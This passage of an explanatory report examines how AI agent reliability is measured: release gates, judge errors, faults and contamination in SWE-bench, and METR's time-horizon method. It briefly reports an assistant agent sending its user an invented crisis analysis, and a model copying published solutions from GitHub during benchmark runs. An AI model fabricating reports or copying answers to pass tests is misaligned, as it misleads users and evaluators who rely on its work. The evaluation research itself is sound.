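| Time taken by normal answers | 40 s | 63% | 0.9% | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 76% | 0.8% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 18% | 0.6% | 35.5 points |
| Unprompted mentions of the operating company | 1.6% | 34% | 0.7% | 2.1 points |
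| Template used by mistake | 1.1% | 24% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Any of the seven | | 98% | 4.5% | |

The share of failed turns would have to nearly double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, before the gate would usually detect the rise. The smallest detectable rise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of users, so halving it takes four times as many users. To detect a rise of half a percentage point, SharpInsight would need about 40 times its 1,136 users.

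Releasing a new version to only a small share of users makes a rise in failures even harder to detect. The experiment split users into two equal halves. If only 5% received the new version, the smallest detectable rise would be about 2.3 times as large, and the failure rate would have to triple to be detected. A new version that passes may be considerably worse than the old one, so a team with few users should ask how large a decline its data can rule out.

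The experiment did not test content quality, which is assessed through sampled audits. Nobody knows whether the gate would detect an update that made the reports even more inconsistent.

A gate that relies on a model judge can also mislead because the judge may make different errors on different versions. If the judge accepts good work at rate *T* and bad work at rate *F*, and both rates are the same for the two versions, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by *T* − *F*, which understates its size but gets the direction right. If the rates differ between versions, the judge can get the direction wrong, especially when the versions are close. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges with actual test results on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. In eight cases, a judge indicated an upgrade that the tests could not establish. Correcting the judges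 with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Ren and Ahn would therefore have to recheck their evaluators on each new version's output.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users may also change their requests when the model changes, so a comparison on fixed prompts may not predict which version will do better in live use.

### Whether the outer loop turns

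Ren and Ahn propose three fixes. The agent would ask for clarification when a prompt of only a few characters would otherwise trigger a long report, stop using a file-summary template when nobody has uploaded a file, and retry empty or truncated answers. Each fix has a target metric, but no target concerns conflicts within reports. None of the fixes had gone live, and neither the release gate nor the triggers for continuous evaluation were connected to the live service, so only the inner loop had completed a cycle. The people who checked the inner loop also run the agent, and AI agents did most of the audit.

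Other teams have completed the outer loop. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that deployed versions of a support agent that failed less often in offline evaluation also tended to get better satisfaction scores from live customers. SharpInsight lacks this link, but the evidence for it comes from the support agent's builders and covers about ten versions. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar process for customer service, in which a new version that passes simulation and inspection is A/B tested against the old one. Running both at once prevents a seasonal change in customers from being mistaken for an effect of the update.

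Anthropic's feedback loop for its coding agent, Claude Code, depended on users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the agent worse for some users. Neither internal use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic reversed or fixed the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days, and found the third with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty that year.

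*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes similar problems in a smaller system, a personal-assistant agent. It documents 22 failures that initially raised no usable alarm and went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, the agent read a captured error page and sent its user an invented analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures, while the system's 4,286 software tests found nothing wrong most of the time.

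Wu then tried to automate that reading with a monitor, described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026). The monitor caught all six known failures in its test set but none of four new kinds. It raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, so there is no way to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct. It also could not have caught 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, because they left no trace in the text that users receive. Wu owns the system and built the monitor with help from Claude. The test was also small, and missing four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that catches up to about half of new failures.

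## SWE-bench and the errors in automatic grading

Code looks easier to grade than a business report, because a program can run it and check the result. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build *SWE-bench*, a widely used test of coding models. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

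In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It responds with a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, along with others that check that nothing else has broken. The model never sees these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. More than half of its patches could not be applied to the code.

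The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular repair, and a different correct repair could fail them. In one task, a user reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a nearly impossible task. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each, and discarded 68.3% of them because at least one checker found a serious fault. It chose 500 of the rest for a new set, SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the rise.

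After such a thorough screening, Epoch AI, a research organisation, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

### What OpenAI's audits found

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed. But the faulty problems make up at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is more than Epoch's upper estimate, and the audit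 didn't cover the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the repair to be written in one particular way. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three issues, but the task described only one of them.

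The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The original repairs are public, and OpenAI had warned in 2024 that this might happen. For the audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a fragment of the description, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from little more than the task's identifier. These examples show that contamination happened, but not how much it raised scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the ten leading systems did better on older repairs. That is weak evidence against contamination, because all the repairs were public before 2025, when those systems appeared.

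Contamination can also let a model pass an unfair test. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced it. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so a pass on such a task may show only that a model remembers the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. Less than five months later, in July 2026, it retracted that recommendation. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers put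 the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

A model that failed every broken task could have scored only about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of those tasks. It may have guessed or remembered the unstated details. Some tests were also so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

### Why grader errors matter most near the top

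A grader can reject correct work or accept faulty work. If *t* is the true success rate, *r* the share of correct solutions the grader rejects and *a* the share of wrong solutions it accepts, then

measured score = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Suppose that both error rates are 5%.

| True success rate | Measured score | Share of recorded failures that were correct work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 5% |
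| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 98% |

For a model that succeeds half the time, the grader wrongly accepts about as many solutions as it wrongly rejects, so the errors cancel out in the score, and nearly every recorded failure is real. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails 10 of 1,000 tasks, but the grader records about 59 failures because it also rejects about 50 correct solutions. If a developer then cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured score rises by less than one percentage point.

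A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true score as (measured score − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*). When scores are high, though, the estimated number of failures depends heavily on *r*. A measured score of 94.1% implies a true score of 99% if the grader rejects 5% of correct work, but 97.9% if it rejects 4%, which more than doubles the estimated failures. If it rejects 6%, the formula gives an impossible 100.1%.

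Rereading every recorded failure would remove the false rejections. This is manageable for a nearly perfect model, but it would not catch wrong patches that the grader accepted. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such patches in Verified. They had AI models write plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 best systems, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right and the old ones rejected no correct patches, the old tests had accepted 83 of the leader's 189 wrong patches, or 44%.

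The new tests are also open to dispute. One of them rejects 25 patches that don't convert a database password to text before passing it on. Yu and colleagues consider this a bug, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a critic might call the conversion another unstated requirement. Yu and colleagues did use AI models to find and loosen tests that rejected equivalent repairs, which should have removed some such cases.

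Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for the opposite error, in which tests reject a correct repair. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a reasonable correct repair could fail a task's tests, and flagged the task only if both models said it could. This flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro's public tasks. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Claude then loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the same loosening was forced on tasks that neither model had flagged. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the resulting gain for each leading system, typically 45 of the 500 tasks, as an upper limit.

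So one correction would lower the average leading system's score by about 15 points, while the other would raise scores by up to about 9. These errors partly cancel in an average, but a developer deciding what to fix has to know which individual runs failed, and both kinds of error add to the number of runs graded wrongly.

The error rates also depend on what is being graded. Claude 2 scored only 1.96%, so the original tests can have accepted very few of its wrong patches, many of which were unusable. Wrong patches from better models are more plausible, so the same tests may accept more of them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University had AI agents try to repair 112 security bugs. Patches from the newest Claude model they tested stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time, but passed the tests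 written by the software's maintainers only about 61% of the time. The 90% figure is too high, because a patch can stop a crash by refusing legitimate input. The 61% figure may be slightly too low, because at least one correct repair failed when the agent's own test file clashed with the maintainers' file.

### Whether a graded score would help

Even with perfect tests, the leading systems would still be hard to rank. Liu and colleagues compared adjacent systems in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard and could not reliably distinguish any adjacent pair. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164 of the 500 tasks.

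Liu and colleagues argue that the 51 unsolved tasks are not simply broken, because human annotators had rated them as harder before any of these systems existed. But Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that no leading system had solved. Flagged tasks also had a success rate more than 50 percentage points lower than unflagged tasks of similar difficulty. Both findings can be true, because a long repair involves more choices that a test can wrongly require.

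In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) blame much of the saturation on pass/fail grading. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. One fault they found is that a single pass or fail carries too little information. Neighbours in SWE-bench Verified's top ten were at most 1.4 points apart, but a comparison on its 500 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. Regrading with the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

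The other fault is that a pass/fail grade gives no credit for beating the standard. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. Its official scores separate the ten best models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, the ten became indistinguishable, although nearly half of all runs on the benchmark had beaten that human. Raising the bar to the contest winner separated the newer models again, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task, so a higher bar shifts the range of ability the grade can measure without widening it.

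Some tests already collect the missing information but discard it. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asks the agent to speed up a database query. The test times the query but records only whether it met a threshold. Three models passed another task every time, but one model's typical solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

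Dong and colleagues propose that a valid result should earn

*s* = min(3, max(0, log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base))),

where *J* is the measured quantity, *J*_base a baseline and *J*_ref the result of a strong reference solution. An invalid result earns 0. If a query takes 8 seconds at first and the reference solution cuts this to 4, an agent that also reaches 4 seconds scores 1. Halving the time again to 2 seconds scores 2, and anything at or below 1 second scores 3. The logarithm makes each halving worth the same, whatever the unit of time, and the limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average.

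A graded score only works if the task produces a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the 30 they sampled from Verified. By the 3/*p* rule, up to about 10% of Verified's tasks could still have one. Most bug repairs, like most refunds, are either right or wrong. For these, Dong and colleagues can offer only a better pass/fail test and a separate record of cost. Even where a graded score can be used, it isn't always more informative. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it distinguished fewer groups of models than pass/fail grading, which already separated the leading models.

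A graded average can also hide unreliability. An agent that scores 3 on one task and fails two others has the same average as an agent that matches the reference on all three. Dong and colleagues therefore report the rate of valid results first and the graded score second. The rate of valid results still comes from a pass/fail test, so it is subject to the same errors as other pass/fail tests.

### Whether the benchmarks repaired themselves

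This history can also be read more favourably, since people found the faults, published them and built better sets. In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, in which they repaired 391 of Pro's 731 tasks and dropped 89. That is 66% of the set, more than double OpenAI's estimate, partly because they also counted faults in the grading software and its set-up. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults. That is about ten weeks' work for one person, a small expense for a benchmark that AI companies quote when they release models. Whenever they revised an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. They also cut the agents off from the internet after one model copied published solutions from GitHub.

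When the new set was released, it already had almost no room to measure improvement among the best models. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). On a subset of 51 hard tasks it solved 98.0%, and even these could not distinguish the four best systems. The benchmark can still compare weaker and cheaper models, and a developer can use it to check that an update hasn't broken anything.

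| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Best score when the audit appeared | Time from release to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 1.96% | 20% | 10 months |
| Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80.9% | 18 months |
| Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% | about 10 months |

OpenAI published the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro only after scores had reached about 80%, when most of the benchmarks' useful range was gone. The delay arose partly because most of a weak model's recorded failures are real, so an engineer who reads them will rarely find a fault in the tests. In the original SWE-bench, the faults were so common that people noticed them when the best system still scored 20%. Rarer faults show up once a capable agent writes a sensible repair and the tests reject it. Dan and colleagues examined failed runs and found 39 suspect tasks that a comparison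 of the instructions with the tests and reference solutions had missed.

Auditing benchmarks before release could shorten the delay. Aggarwal and Hu's method needs only the description and the tests, so a benchmark's developers could apply it before any agent attempts the tasks. It is less dependable on Pro, where it caught 78% of the known unfair tasks, and it isn't designed to find tests that are too weak. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would at least stop known faults from affecting the headline score.

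Frequent replacement of benchmarks makes progress harder to track. Dong and colleagues examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 of their leading models. Only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those of the same company's previous leading model. A developer that switches tests with every release can't tell whether a new agent fails less often than the old one unless it runs both on the same tests.

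The repairs also changed what the benchmark measures. Many of them added a requirement that the tests had enforced but the instructions had left out. This makes the grading fairer, but people who report real bugs omit such details, and a developer has to infer them or ask. An agent that solves 99.4% of fully specified tasks may do much worse on the reports its users write.

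## METR's time horizon and the limits of its task suite

Unlike a pass rate, METR's time horizon has no maximum, because it is a length of task in human working time. A model that masters one-hour tasks can move on to ten-hour tasks, and both results fit on the same chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
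|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025. The scale has no maximum, but METR still needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and it began to run out of them in 2026.

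### From task times to a horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, counts 170 in the original suite: 66 single-step tasks that take people at most 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. Lee's examples include questions about the syntax of a programming language, which are among the easiest tasks. In a task of about eight hours, the programmer speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. In one of about 30 hours, they repair a robot's control software so that the robot follows curved paths even when its wheels slip.

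METR pays programmers to do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate if nobody did. The horizon is measured in these human times, not in how long the agent runs, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less than 12 hours.

The models then attempt the same tasks. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with typically eight attempts per task, each of which passes or fails. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

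*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))).

Here *t* is the task's length and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope *β* sets how quickly success declines, because each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^*β*.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 with each doubling of human time. The study also applied the method to other benchmarks, but it left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, because the link between human time and success was then too weak for a horizon to mean much.

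For each model, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 80%. If a benchmark publishes only a model's overall score, that score isn't enough to estimate both *h* and *β*, so METR assumes a slope *β* of 0.6 and solves for *h*. With that fixed slope, every model's 80% horizon would be about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so it would provide no separate evidence about reliability.

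### What the curve implies about reliability

In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.37 doublings shorter. The odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1 over those doublings, so *β* = ln 4 / 2.37, or about 0.585, which is close to the average slope. A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, which the curve reaches 7.85 doublings (ln 99 / 0.585) below 16 hours, at about four minutes.

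That figure is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the inputs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours. One can also replace the logistic curve with the constant risk of failure per minute that Ord proposed. The table shows the longest task each version allows at a given success rate, assuming a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Logistic, 3 h 6 min at 80% | Logistic, 4 h at 80% | Constant risk |
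|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 4 h | 5 h 9 min |
| 90% | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 47 min | 2 h 26 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 51 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 10 min | 14 min |

The estimates at 80% differ by less than a factor of two, but those at 99% differ by more than a factor of three. The logistic curve can also make a model that does better on long tasks appear less reliable on short ones, even if nobody has seen it fail a short task. METR puts the 50% horizon at "at least" 16 hours. If the true figure is 32 hours and the 80% horizon is still 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve is flatter, and its 99% point falls from four minutes to 50 seconds.

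Testing the 99% point directly would require many more short tasks. By the rule used for driverless taxis, a model must succeed 299 times in a row to show 99% reliability. At eight attempts per task, it would have to pass every attempt on 38 tasks of about the same length. Even this would not be enough, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. The tasks would also have to be almost free of grading errors.

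Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to reports that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. He argued that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% success and more at 95%, and that a chart based on 50% success does not measure reliability at all.

He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over 16-hour jobs. The 50% horizon can also rise a lot without a large rise in the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in METR's first test of the model, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

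METR has also long published 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons over the whole series. The 50% horizon has a statistical advantage, because a model both passes and fails tasks near that length often enough to fix the position of the curve. This advantage disappears when the suite has few tasks long enough to make the model fail half the time. For Mythos Preview, METR has far more tasks around three hours than around sixteen, so the 80% horizon is probably better supported. The longest tasks still affect it, though, because METR fits a single curve to all the tasks.

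### How the suite ran out

Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026. In January, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), but according to the report it was already nearly saturated. Only five of its tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for few of the long tasks.

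When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores cluster below a maximum. Lee compares METR's scale with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's estimates keep rising instead, but their confidence intervals widen because models fail too few tasks to show where their ability ends.

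The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, equal to about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours.

Five long tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves four of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 28% to 99%. Running the model eight times on each task shows whether it got lucky on a particular attempt, but there are still only five tasks to represent all the long work people do.

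Analysis choices also matter more when data are scarce. METR found a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

The choice of tasks can affect the trend as well as individual estimates. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth per year from roughly 10-fold to 17-fold. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity from the old one.

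### Why longer baselines cost more

Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Getting three successful attempts at each of ten such tasks would take 4,800 hours and cost at least $240,000, before bonuses and payment for failed attempts. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A programmer can fit a four-hour task around a job, but 160 hours is four weeks of full-time work, and Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

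A failed attempt also wastes more when the task is long. If half of all attempts fail after the full time, METR has to pay for 320 hours of work to get one 160-hour baseline. Long tasks often need specialised knowledge, so fewer people can do them. And if a model's horizon doubles, the tasks needed to measure it take people twice as long, so each baseline costs twice as much even if AI prices fall.

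Some forecasters avoid the problem by inferring horizons from other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Naam reports that, among models METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This approach requires no new human baselines, but it assumes that a relationship observed on shorter tasks continues on longer ones, which forecasters cannot check without long tasks.

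### Whether human time measures difficulty

The horizon depends on estimates of how long the tasks take people, and critics have challenged those estimates on several grounds. Witkin argues that METR's sample of people is too small and too unusual. METR recruited its programmers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It used 286 successful attempts to set the lengths of the 97 software tasks in the original suite, an average of about three per task.

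He also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also offered the programmers bonuses. One, for success, was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. Another, for finishing faster than everyone else, was the full rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that takes four hours on average, somebody paid $60 an hour would earn another $60 by working an hour longer, but could lose a $240 bonus. With only about three people per task, each had a fair chance of being the fastest. The scheme therefore gave people a reason to work quickly, though it doesn't guarantee that they worked at their natural speed.

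METR's programmers come to each task without experience of the project, so people who know it well may be much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long such people would take. Naam puts the gap at up to tenfold, so a "16-hour" task might take someone who knows the project less than two hours. A company that compares the horizon with its own staff's times could therefore expect far too much of an agent.

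Another bias runs the opposite way, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who failed or gave up might have needed much longer to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The reanalysis also estimated how uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's programmers were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, for example, could become 7 or 37 hours.

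The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line without changing its slope, though an error that grows with task length would change it. Suppose horizons seem to rise from 1 hour to 64 hours in two years, doubling every four months. If the longest tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, horizons rose only to 32 hours, and the doubling time is 4.8 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the opposite error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster.

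Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raise a more basic objection, that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty for an AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. People took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes on one task, which was to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. That time alone doesn't show whether a model would find the task easy because it can read the 3,000-word specification at once, or hard because the rules have so many exceptions.

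Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test METR's assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere the curve was close to METR's straight line.

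This supports METR's method for long tasks, which matter most for current models, but undermines comparisons across the whole chart. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and o1, with horizons of 4 and 40 minutes, lie on either side of most of the flat stretch, so part of the apparent progress between them may have required relatively little improvement in ability. GPT-5's horizon is 5,400 times as long as GPT-2's, but it makes little sense to say that it can do tasks 5,400 times as hard.

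### What the tasks leave out

Even perfect measurements of human completion times would only describe work that resembles METR's tasks. Witkin's criticism starts from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake severely. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. The refund agent's job differs on several of these points, since the agent has to negotiate with customers, follow a policy that may change, and avoid payments it can't recover.

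METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messier. No model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. But METR also found in that paper that scores on the messier and cleaner halves improved at similar rates, so messiness lowered success rates without obviously slowing improvement. METR compared early models on tasks that were all scored automatically, even the messiest, so the comparison can't show that progress is equally fast on work that can't be scored that way.

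Epoch AI raises the same problem about its own finding that AI progress had accelerated on three measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Developers can therefore train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. Naam finds that in OpenAI's and Google's records of real research work, models manage far shorter tasks than one would expect from METR's chart.

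Some of METR's tasks may also have leaked into training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in the software part of the original suite. Solutions were public for 11 of these, and the tasks themselves were public for another ten. Leaks would raise scores unevenly, and could exaggerate the trend if newer models had seen more of the solutions than older ones. But leaks can't explain success on tasks that METR kept private.

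A model's horizon also depends on its token budget, which limits how much text it can process and produce during a task, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026. If an agent reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt fails even if its approach was sound. Long tasks usually need more tokens, so a tight budget would shorten the horizon most for the models that can work longest. A fair comparison of two models must therefore account for their budgets, and a user who allows an agent fewer tokens than the testers did should expect a shorter horizon.

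### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite, TH2, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also describes the addition of more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgement on which models still do worse than on coding.

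To avoid the cost of full baselines, METR estimated how difficult many of the new tasks would be for people. The new tasks extend the top of the scale, because some are clearly longer than the old ones and the best models can fail them. However, task lengths at that end are less certain. Without a timed attempt showing that at least one person could finish a 160-hour task in that time, the figure depends on somebody's judgement of work that perhaps nobody has done.

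METR's reported doubling time is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is almost the same as the 109 days the original suite gave for the period since 2024, and slower than TH1.1's 89 days. At this rate, horizons still grow about tenfold in a year. The agreement with the original suite is some evidence that the fast trend was not just a product of one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups, because METR designed all the suites. It also doesn't rule out an error in the estimated human times that grows with task length.

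At this pace, new tasks soon become too short. Extending the longest task from 30 hours to 160 covers 2.4 doublings, or about nine months of progress. One baseline for the 160-hour task would take a person four weeks of full-time work, after METR had designed and checked the task and found someone willing to do it. METR can build tasks faster if it estimates how long they take people, but it will then have less and less measured human work to compare the estimates with.

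METR could check the estimates by timing people on a random sample of the new tasks, but this would not help with open-ended work when experts disagree on the grade. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. A longer suite extends the range of time horizons METR can measure, but only for work that a program can score.

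## Whether more accurate agents are also more reliable

METR's curve gives an agent's reliability on short tasks only by extrapolation. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly, by running agents on the same tasks several times and then changing the conditions. They found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. If that is right, developers can't count on better models to make agents reliable.

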